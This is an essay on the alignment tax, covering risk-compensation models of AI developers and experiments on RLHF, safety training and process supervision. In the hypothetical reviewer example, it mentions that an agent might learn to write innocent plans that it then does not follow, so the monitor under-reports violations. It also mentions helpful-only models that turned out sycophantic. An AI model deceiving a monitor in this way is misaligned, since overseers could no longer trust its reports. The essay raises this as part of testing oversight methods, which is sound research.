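Suppose an alignment team trains a coding agent with the help of a second model, the reviewer. Before the agent acts, the reviewer reads its plan and gives it two scores. One is for whether the plan is likely to work, and the other is for whether it stays within what the user has authorized. Training rewards the agent for both. The team also trains a version without the authorization score, and gets these invented results:

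| Training | Tasks finished | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50% | 4% |
| Reviewer gives both scores | 60% | 1% |
| Reviewer scores only whether the plan will work | 61% | 4% |

Whether the method is good on balance depends on the answers to three questions.

#### Would developers have found the performance gain anyway?

Product teams want agents that waste fewer attempts, so they would probably have tried something similar. If they would soon have reached 60% with a method that doesn't improve safety, the alignment team has added the whole safety benefit and sped up capabilities very little. If they would have found the same two-score reviewer, the alignment team has added little to either safety or capabilities.

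Guest and colleagues think that accidental capability gains from alignment work may be small, because so many people are pursuing such gains on purpose. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner is less reassured. He estimated that there were about 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers. But only 50 or so papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 dealt with making deep learning robust to unusual inputs, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that subfield's output. Few of those papers were written with very advanced AI in mind. Steiner guesses that an alignment researcher is effectively competing with about ten others.

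#### Can developers take the gain and leave the safety behind?

In the table, the reviewer's safety part can be separated from the part that improves performance. A developer who drops the authorization score keeps the whole gain and finishes one more task in a hundred. So although the reviewer as a whole has a negative alignment tax of ten points, its safety part has a positive tax of one point.

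If most failed tasks instead failed because the agent wandered into files and systems unrelated to the job, dropping the authorization score might reduce the share of tasks finished to 52%. Eight of the ten points would then depend on the safety part, so a company that cared only about performance would keep it.

This difference matters for AE Studio's current position. AE Studio expects future models to keep learning after release, and argues that their alignment will survive only if it makes them more capable, because further improvement will then preserve it. That would be true of the agent that falls to 52%, but training the agent in the table for performance alone would tend to gradually remove the safety part.

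Someone could also use the whole method for a different purpose. The 2026 conference paper *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit* argues that techniques for preventing harmful output can serve censorship and manipulation equally well. For instance, a government could have the reviewer score whether a plan avoids forbidden subjects. For this reason, *Safety isn’t safety without a social model* advises researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

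#### Does the safety part address failures expected in more capable systems?

The reviewer can judge the agent's plans as long as it understands them. To test whether it still can as agents improve, the team could train stronger agents, secretly give some of them unauthorized aims, and count how many of those the same reviewer catches. If it catches nine in ten when the two models are equally capable, but three in ten when the agent is much stronger, the method makes current products safer but does little to make later ones safer.

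The team should also count unauthorized actions from a record of what the agent did, because the agent might learn to write innocent plans and then not follow them. The reviewer would then report fewer violations while the real number stayed the same. This is a version of tailcalled's objection to RLHF that the team can check.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* criticizes RLHF on similar grounds, arguing that it helps greatly in making AI fit to sell but does little to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. More favourable observers also think present methods fall short. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's account of a 2026 interview, the AI researcher Owain Evans regards today's helpful chatbots as a success for alignment but thinks AGI will need to be far more reliable. Similarly, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) presents more capable models as better aligned on several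 measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

#### How the answers combine

Suppose the reviewer brings advanced AI three months closer, and each year of lost time adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The acceleration then adds half a point to the risk. Suppose also that the safety part would reduce the risk by 1.5 points if every developer kept it and it still worked in more capable systems.

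In a favourable case, both conditions hold and other developers would have found most of the performance gain anyway, so the acceleration adds only 0.1 points of risk and the overall risk falls by 1.4 points. In an unfavourable case, nobody else would have found the gain, 60% of developers keep the safety part, and a tenth of its protection lasts. The safety benefit is then 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.09 points, and the overall risk rises by about 0.4 points. The agent's performance improves by ten points in both cases.

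### Whether the origin of the gain matters

The reviewer is capabilities work in the sense that it helps the agent finish more tasks. It can also be valuable safety work. If a product team had invented the same reviewer to save compute, and other developers had been equally close to finding it, every number above would be the same. Whether a gain came from alignment research therefore doesn't matter in itself. Steiner similarly writes that whether research is good on balance depends on what everyone else in the field is doing.

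Capabilities work can also improve safety. A commenter on the 2025 essay expected that techniques companies develop to improve step-by-step reasoning will also help, at very little cost, to keep agents following their instructions. The commenter thought OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about its safety rules before answering, was probably one example. Someone who judged methods by their origin would class this as capabilities work and might overlook its safety benefit.

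A method's origin is still useful evidence when the answers to the three questions are uncertain. Alignment researchers are more likely than product teams to have chosen a failure that will matter in advanced systems, which counts in favour of their methods. But they are also more likely to have developed a method before there was a market for it. Steiner gives RLHF as an example, because Christiano worked on it for alignment before profit-seeking researchers did. An early discovery adds more safety than one that others were about to make, but it also speeds up capabilities more.

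## Formal models of how developers respond when safety becomes cheaper

The reviewer example assumed that developers who adopt a safer method change nothing else. But a developer who can achieve the same safety with fewer resources may put the rest into performance, which is a form of risk compensation. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) gives the classic example, the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

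Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort, and each unit of performance needs t units of safety to hold the risk constant. The most performance it can reach at that risk is 100 ÷ (1 + t). With t at 0.5, that is 66.7 units of performance and 33.3 of safety. Safety research then halves t to 0.25, and the developer has several options:

- It can leave its spending alone. Performance stays at 66.7, which now needs only 16.7 units of safety, so the developer has twice as much safety as it needs to keep the old level of risk.
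- It can raise performance to 80 and cut safety to 20. The risk is the same as before, so the whole gain has gone into speed.
- It can raise performance to 90 and cut safety to 10, although 90 units of performance need 22.5. Its AI is now more dangerous than it was before the research.

The option a developer would choose depends on what it wants, what it fears and what its rivals are doing, so the choice can't be predicted from the arithmetic alone. Formal models make different assumptions about all three.

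### A developer with no rivals

In Trammell's model, people outside a company do an amount of safety work S, and the company then chooses how much capability C to deploy. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls as capability grows and rises with safety work. The outcome is worth zero to the company if there is a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value it places on a world without AI.

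One more unit of capability raises the value of success by a fraction 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction 1/S. The company adds capability until these fractions are equal, which happens at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, it deploys nothing. The table uses k = 10, and its last two columns also assume that capability above 30 is of no use to the company.

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 30 | Chance of survival |
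|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 60 | 50 | 43% | 30 | 61% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 30 | 74% |
| 300 | 290 | 38% | 30 | 90% |

Without the limit, every increase in safety work in the table makes a catastrophe more likely. Trammell compares this to a government that pays for better ways to grow carrots. Carrots become cheaper, so people buy more of them, and some people buy fewer potatoes. Safety work likewise reduces the risk of adding capability, and the company may then add so much more capability that it ends up less safe.

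With the limit, survival becomes more likely again once the company has all the capability it can use. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because passengers would gain very little from a more reckless pilot.

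The model's implications for AI depend heavily on how much developers are holding back out of fear. A commenter thought they were barely holding back and might never do so, in which case safety work has no restraint to undo and is simply good. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, but expected more once companies could build systems that offer enormous benefits along with large risks. He also suggested that RLHF, by making AI more reliable, may already have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

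The same commenter also argued for safety work on the grounds that, if developers do hold back, the main danger may come from whichever one thinks the risk is lowest and goes ahead. Much technical research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which would make it less likely that one developer goes ahead while the others hold back.

### Rivals and a ceiling on performance

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for performance. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates the question with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but several years later deployed systems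 are as risky as ever. Because each company wants to beat the others, they have used the method to build more capable and riskier systems than they would have dared to build before.

In this model too, developers can reach a performance ceiling, beyond which any improvement is prohibitively expensive. Suppose the ceiling in the 100-unit example is 75, and competition pushes developers to put everything they save into performance until they reach it. If research lowers t from 0.5 to 0.4, performance rises from 66.7 to 71.4 and the risk doesn't change. At t = 0.33, developers reach the ceiling, still with no reduction in risk. If t falls further to 0.25, they need 18.75 units of safety but have 25 left to spend on it, so they become safer unless they keep the money. A small cut in the alignment tax can therefore leave risk unchanged when a larger cut would have reduced it.

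Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies are already moving as fast as they can. Careful companies have room to speed up, which would offset some of the safety gain. This complicates the case for lowering the alignment tax, because careless companies are also the least willing to sacrifice anything for safety. The tax may have to fall almost to zero before they adopt a safer method.

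Methods with a negative tax avoid that problem but may create another by raising the ceiling itself. Modeling Cooperation mentions this possibility in a footnote and expects some risk compensation in that case, though probably less than among companies far below the ceiling.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, reaches a similar result for two countries. In its model, each country learns more about a technology over time and decides whether to deploy it or wait. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. A safety improvement makes any version less dangerous, but it can tempt a country to deploy a version it would otherwise have avoided. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk.

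Between bitter enemies, a safety improvement can be smaller and still reduce the overall risk than between countries that are only moderately hostile. Bitter enemies are already willing to deploy the dangerous version, so making it safer tempts them less. This is a reason to expect more from safety research when hostility is high, but not a reason to favor hostility, which never makes the race safer in the model.

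### What happens when compute gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same trade-off between safety and performance to study compute, the computing power that developers buy. The race in their model works like this:

1. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety.
2. Its performance is B × (performance compute)^β. The exponent β measures how well performance scales with compute.
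3. Its safety is A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or 90%. A high θ means that safety gets much more expensive as performance improves, which is how the model represents a large alignment tax.
4. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. If two developers have performance of 60 and 40, their chances are 60% and 40%.
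5. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost d. All of them pay for their compute either way.

In the basic version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and in a second version only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the equations by hand, so they used a computer to search for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. They checked each of their claims at many settings of the model but did not prove them.

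When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if it is smaller. Suppose cheaper compute leads a developer to double both its safety compute and its performance compute. Doubling safety compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^α, while doubling performance compute divides them by 2^(θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Starting from a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, doubling both kinds of compute lowers that chance to 86% if θ is 2 and raises it to 91% if θ is 0.5.

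This gives tax reduction a possible benefit unrelated to adoption. If research brought θ below the threshold, the steady fall in compute prices would start to make the race safer instead of more dangerous. Whether real AI is above or below the threshold is unknown. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness improve similarly as language models grow, but the harmlessness of a chatbot's answers is very different from the probability of a disaster.

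Subsidies for a single developer have less predictable effects. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, for the same reason that cheaper compute can. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. The latter result assumes the developer only wants to win. If it also wants the most capable AI for its own sake, it may keep investing in capability.

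Which developer to subsidize depends on the tax, θ. When θ is fairly high, it is safer to help the developer that is better at turning compute into performance, since a longer lead reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, however, subsidizing nobody is safest. When θ is low and anyone can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is better, because helping the stronger one would extend its lead and force the weaker one to cut corners.

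Helping the more careful developer does not reliably improve safety either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, this help improves safety when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but it can backfire when the two hold similar views. Under many settings, subsidizing the developer that worries less about a disaster is better. The subsidy eases the competitive pressure on that developer, and its more careful rival sacrifices less safety to keep up.

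#### What happens when safety itself gets cheaper

Cheaper compute differs from a lower alignment tax because it helps developers buy performance as well as safety. But the same equations can also model cheaper safety, since better safety research would raise A, the amount of safety a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The table shows what happens when A doubles from 10 to 20 for two identical developers, either of whom can cause a disaster. It sets α and β at 0.5, B at 1, the price of compute at 0.1 and the cost of a disaster at 1.

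| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no disaster before | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| After, if developers don't change their spending | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| After, once they do | 86.6% | 88.1% |
| Change in compute spent on performance | +9% | +40% |
| Change in compute spent on safety | −31% | −26% |

The race becomes safer in both cases, but the developers' response offsets 22% of the gain when performance has no effect on the cost of safety, and 39% when it does. The 22% comes mostly from developers spending less on safety rather than going faster. Trammell calls this drop in spending "crowding out" and omits it from his own model.

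### How much speed a safety gain buys

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches similar figures with a differently built model. Three companies race from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how much to use for capabilities research. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all. Gan sets the model up so that the companies use 50% of their compute for capabilities research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement.

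In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63% if the companies kept dividing their compute as before. Instead, they raise the share they devote to capabilities to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. At the higher levels of productivity that Gan tried, the companies' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

The companies speed up because slowing down has become less useful. In the model, a slower company reaches each dangerous stage with more safety knowledge. When safety research is more productive, the company has more of that knowledge anyway, so an extra month of delay removes less danger. Even a single rule that set the same speed for all three companies would then allow a slightly faster pace, though the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 5.8% to 4.9%. Both figures are low because of the speed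 limit, which reduces risk much more in this model than better safety research does.

Making companies do more safety research has a similar effect. If each company had to use 25% of its compute for safety, it would increase the share it devotes to capabilities to the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%.

The companies in Gan's model also race faster when safety research is made a quarter *less* productive. They spend the maximum of 95% on capabilities, because they no longer learn enough from waiting to justify the delay. A field that is very bad at safety research may therefore move as fast as one that is very good at it.

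Gan describes two other models from 2026. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. By lowering the risk, cheaper safety could therefore make an endless race possible, although that race would be less dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more companies divide a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed.

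A fourth model from the same year, in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), suggests that fear of catastrophe may not restrain companies. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and each would suffer from a catastrophe whichever of them caused it. The loss therefore appears on both sides of the decision and cancels out, so the players race as if the danger did not exist. Tan finds that the harm from racing too early shrinks as safety research nears completion.

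If this is right, developers show little restraint that cheaper safety could remove, so most of its benefit should survive. But the harm from a catastrophe drops out of a developer's decision only if the developer faces the same danger whether it deploys or waits. A company with a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys can lower its own risk by letting a more careful rival, with a 5% chance, go first. The company may still prefer to race, but its choice now depends partly on how bad the catastrophe would be.

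### A tax that changes with capability

All of these models treat the alignment tax as a fixed feature of the technology. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets it vary with the technology's capability. For each level of capability, he asks how much people must have invested in safety, relative to their investment in capability, to avoid disaster.

Problems differ in how much continuing effort they need. Engineers solved the loss of data in noisy signals with error-correcting codes, which take very little effort to keep using. Computer security has no such solution, because each advance gives attackers new openings. Most problems seem to fall in between, needing a large effort at first and a smaller one indefinitely.

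Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, rise to a peak and then settle at some lower level. Weak technology can't do much harm, so it needs little safety work. Mature technology needs only the safeguards, because people have already done the safety research. In between, the technology is dangerous and people are still working out how to make it safe. For AI, he suspects the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

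Lowering the alignment tax at one capability level may do very little at another. Suppose the necessary tax is 5% for today's assistants, 30% for systems about as capable as people, 300% for mildly superintelligent systems and 20% for mature ones, and that developers will accept a tax of up to 50%. Research that halves the tax for today's assistants would leave the 300% peak unchanged, and even halving the peak would leave a tax of 150%, three times what developers will accept. A reviewer model that is ineffective at checking much stronger agents would lower the tax mainly for today's assistants.

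The outlook is better if safety is a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt also draws contour lines that show how much risk remains at each level of investment. Developers who invest 50% in safety when they need 300% are taking a large risk, and halving the requirement would probably reduce that risk even though they would still fall short. When people know little about how hard a problem is, as may be true of AI, the contours are far apart, which means that risk falls gradually as investment rises.

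Risk compensation also makes the order of events matter. If developers use the savings from today's lower tax to move faster, they reach the tax's peak sooner. Cotton-Barratt thinks a sudden rise in the tax may be harder to coordinate around than a gradual one. He also thinks that after a large jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while. Companies used to a low tax would find that difficult.

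### Research that tips a company into deploying

Trammell's model contains a simple version of the earlier argument about household robots, that safety research can do harm by making a dangerous product fit to sell. In the table above, the company deploys nothing until safety work exceeds 10, so the research that takes safety work past 10 creates the risk.

A threshold makes this easier to see. Suppose a company will deploy a system if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is at most 5%. This is probably higher than the rest of the world would accept, since the company gets most of the profit and bears only part of the loss. Safety research halves the danger, with these results:

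| Danger before the research | Danger after | Risk to the world before | Risk to the world after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0% (not deployed) | 0% (not deployed) |
| 8% | 4% | 0% (not deployed) | 4% |
| 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The research does harm only in the middle row, and only if nobody else would have deployed the system. A bolder rival that accepts risks of up to 10% would have deployed at 8%, so the research would halve a risk that the world already faced. When there are many developers, at least one would usually have deployed anyway, so the argument that the research does harm is strongest for systems that every developer able to build them would otherwise consider too risky to deploy.

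The effect also becomes stronger when a company misjudges its own safety. If research fixes the visible failures and persuades the company that the danger has fallen from 8% to 4% when it is still 8%, the risk to the world rises from zero to 8%. Trammell therefore recommends safety work whose effectiveness companies underestimate. A commenter added that it is worth telling people when a project is less effective than they believe.

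### Which results depend on the equations

The most dependable result is that calculations overestimate the benefit of a lower alignment tax if they assume developers won't change their behaviour. Developers who are holding back for the sake of safety offset some of the gain in Gan's model and in the worked example from Jensen and colleagues' equations. They can offset all of it in the safety-performance model, and more than all of it in Trammell's model and Stafford and colleagues' model. Developers who already go as fast as they can have much less room to offset the gain.

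It is less certain that cheaper safety can make things worse overall. In Trammell's model, it does so only if the company can still use more capability and prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe. The size of the effect also depends on the model's assumption that doubling safety work lets a company double its capability at no extra risk. Modeling Cooperation reports that, in the safety-performance model, total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner. It considers this highly unlikely in practice. Stafford and colleagues find that cheaper safety can make things worse, but only while the technology is still fairly unsafe. Jensen and colleagues' rule about compute prices also depends on the assumption that safety and performance both follow power laws with constant exponents.

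Another assumption is that developers adopt whichever safety measures reduce risk most for their cost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* accepts this for a well-meaning developer in a hurry, or for one whose safety-minded staff can bargain for the changes they want. But a company under pressure from regulators or the public will choose measures that satisfy those groups, so it may ignore a cheap and effective method that outsiders can't verify and pay for an expensive one that they can. In that case, a lower tax makes adoption only somewhat more likely.

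Redwood Research also points to an effect in the opposite direction. If each further gain in capability is worth less to a well-meaning developer than the last, anything that makes the developer more capable leads it to devote more resources to safety. A method with a negative alignment tax could have this effect. Rivals soon pick up each other's advances, though, which would weaken the effect.

None of these models includes capabilities externalities, which do harm in addition to that from risk compensation. Suppose a method would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points if nobody changed their behaviour. If developers offset between 22% and 39% of that reduction by taking more risk, as in the worked example, the method lowers the chance by only 1.2 to 1.6 points. In any break-even calculation, this smaller reduction has to outweigh the lost time.

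## Experiments on what alignment training adds to and takes from performance

Training experiments are attempts to measure the size of the alignment tax, which formal models have to assume. They usually compare the scores of a model trained for safety with those of another model, and the result depends largely on which other model is chosen, as it did with InstructGPT.

### Small models lost ability and large ones gained it

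In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested one of the simplest alignment methods. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, 4,600 words in total, and placed them in front of each request. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python code, this prompt made the small models much worse but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. But small changes in the formatting of that test changed the scores far more than the prompt did, so a tax of a point or two on one benchmark may mean very little.

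The InstructGPT experiment used a much more intensive method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Even after OpenAI mixed pretraining data into the later training, the model scored below GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation from French, though it overtook GPT-3 at choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

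The two main stages of this training took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing for the largest model, or 1.8% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). This doesn't count labellers, staff and failed experiments. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for what their customers wanted. A critic can read the same figures as evidence of a large capabilities externality, though preference scores don't measure how much the method sped up the industry. That question became much more pressing after ChatGPT.

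The tests for toxic language make it harder to count InstructGPT as a safety success. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When people asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that InstructGPT had no training in harmlessness. They trained their own models, also at Anthropic, to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers in ordinary conversations, and in separate conversations tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two. After RLHF on both sets of choices, small models had a lower average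 score than before on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also included a few solved examples.

The difference between those two results suggests where the gain came from. Solved examples show a base model what kind of answer the question calls for. If RLHF had taught the large models new facts or better reasoning, they should have kept their lead when both versions saw the examples. They didn't, so RLHF probably taught them mostly to recognize what a question was asking for. (It may also have suited large models better because the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.)

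Bai and colleagues also found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Large models were less affected. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight reduced the accuracy of helpfulness judgements by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and 1.5% in the largest. But some early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, a problem that users would notice at once but multiple-choice tests would not detect.

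### The comparison that isolates the safety part

The invented scores below show how much the measured tax can change when the baseline is a helpful-only model instead of a base model. All three models had the same pretraining, and the second and third used equal compute for later training.

| Model | Useful tasks completed | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 35% |
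| Helpful-only model | 72% | 96% |
| Released model | 70% | 4% |

The released model has a negative tax of 30 points compared with the base model and a positive tax of 2 points compared with the helpful-only model. Training for usefulness added 32 points but made the model far more likely to do harm. Safety training then removed nearly all of the harm and lowered the score by 2 points. A developer who advertises the 30 points as a benefit of safety is therefore crediting safety training with a gain that came from training for usefulness. If the released model had scored 74%, safety training itself would have had a negative tax, and AE Studio's argument would apply to it.

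The released model and the helpful-only model should be compared at equal training compute, because safety training uses compute that could have made the model more helpful. Suppose the released model received 90 units of helpfulness training and 10 of safety training, and scores 70%. A helpful-only model trained for only 90 units might score 71%, which would put the tax at one point. Training it on helpfulness for the other 10 units as well might raise its score to 72%, which would put the full tax at two points.

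Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than their helpful and harmless ones, which were still very helpful. Developers still make both kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several helpful-only versions, which the company used to track dangerous capabilities during training. A company with such versions could measure the alignment tax on ordinary tasks with little extra effort.

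Outside researchers seldom have access to them, so they use released models from which someone has removed the refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions altered in this way, to test whether safety training disadvantages users of some languages more than others. On general benchmarks, *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) found average losses of 0% to 0.6% in one kind of altered model and about 12% to 20% in another. If refusals had been lowering performance, the altered models should have scored higher than the originals, but on average they did not.

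This is only modest evidence that safety training imposes no alignment tax. Removing refusals from a finished model doesn't recover the compute used to train them, and these benchmarks contain few of the borderline requests that a cautious model wrongly refuses. The larger losses probably reflect damage from the removal itself, so they shouldn't count as evidence that safety training improves performance either.

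Genuine helpful-only training has side effects too. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes helpful-only models that were misaligned in other ways or still refused some requests. Most were sycophantic or hard to steer. A flattering model might win more votes from users while doing worse work. The difference between a helpful-only model and a released one can therefore include side effects of both kinds of training.

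### Reasoning models before and after safety training

Research on reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, has mostly used a different baseline. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax by comparing a reasoning model with itself before safety training:

Δ = J(after) − J(before)

Here J is the model's score on reasoning tasks. If it solves 60% of problems before safety training and 54% afterwards, Δ is −6 and the tax is six points. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax. This comparison removes the head start that InstructGPT had over GPT-3, because both versions can already answer questions. The two versions still differ in training compute, since the earlier one has had less training.

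By this measure, *Safety Tax* (2025) found an alignment tax. Training ordinary models to reason made them better at solving problems but less safe. A second round of training on safe answers restored much of the safety but lowered reasoning scores on all three benchmarks. The scores may have fallen because the safe answers came from a different model with a different style. But a model closely related to the one that wrote them also improved less in safety, so the trade-off remained.

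The result applies to a pipeline that teaches reasoning first and safety afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, defining the safety tax so that safety training "inevitably" reduces general performance. That is too strong, because alignment training did not reduce the general performance of Anthropic's larger models in 2022.

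Several groups have since tried to shrink this tax:

- *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier attempts, including shorter reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.
- *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, so that they stay close to its usual style. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this gave better safety than a standard form of reinforcement learning, with similar reasoning and much less training time.
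- *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates which directions of change in the parameters affect general ability, and keeps safety training away from them. It tests this against simpler remedies, such as averaging the parameters of the original and safety-trained models.

Work like this has a smaller capabilities externality than InstructGPT did. A remedy that takes a safe model from 54% back to 60% only restores the unsafe version's performance. Companies that want a safe model give up less performance, but the remedy doesn't help a company that would have released the unsafe version anyway, unless the same method also prevents losses in other kinds of training.

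For AI agents, the trade-off may be harder to remove. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained four models for safety, for helpfulness and for both, in various orders. Safety gained in an early stage mostly survived later helpfulness training. But across all the runs, models that gained more of one quality tended to gain less of the other, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. None of the models learned to be both safe and helpful, even when the training rewarded both at once. The experiment used one benchmark, one training method and no model near the state of the art, so models might well learn to be both with better training.

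### Process supervision won the test and lost the market

The best-known experiment to claim a negative tax concerns process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared it at OpenAI with outcome supervision, which considers only the result. They trained reward models to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems, as follows:

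1. A version of GPT-4 that had not had RLHF wrote many solutions to each problem, one step per line.
2. For process supervision, people marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, usually stopping at the first mistake. They mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current reward model rated highly. The final set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.
3. The process reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct. Its score for a solution was the product of these probabilities, so three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score about 0.41.
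4. The outcome reward model learned from 100 solutions per problem, which a computer had marked by checking the final answer.
5. On 500 other problems, each reward model picked its favourite from as many as 1,860 solutions, and the team counted how many of the picks had the right answer.

The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both the outcome reward model and a simple majority vote among the answers, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. It also won on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, where each method chose from 100 solutions:

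| Exam | Questions | Process | Outcome | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics competitions | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with much smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again performed better with every amount of data. Some of its advantage came from the automatic grading used for outcome supervision, which marks a solution as correct if it reaches the right answer, even by bad reasoning. When the large reward model graded whole solutions instead, outcome supervision improved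 but still performed worse than process supervision.

The paper concludes that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds the qualification "at least in the math domain". The performance gain is convincing, but the alignment benefits were not tested. Lightman and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for steps people endorse will be easier to understand and less likely to exploit a flawed measure of success. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the result objected that the experiments were about capabilities and were related to safety only by analogy. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among ways to make models more capable, with a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision.

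The baseline matters here too, because the negative tax means that one way of training a model to recognize good mathematics beat another. The tax was also negative only for performance. The development tax was positive, since OpenAI had to pay people to label steps, while computers can check final answers almost for free.

#### Did developers adopt it?

Lightman and colleagues hoped that process supervision's better performance would lead developers to adopt it. Published reports on reasoning models suggest that most developers did not adopt it, at least for the main stage of training.

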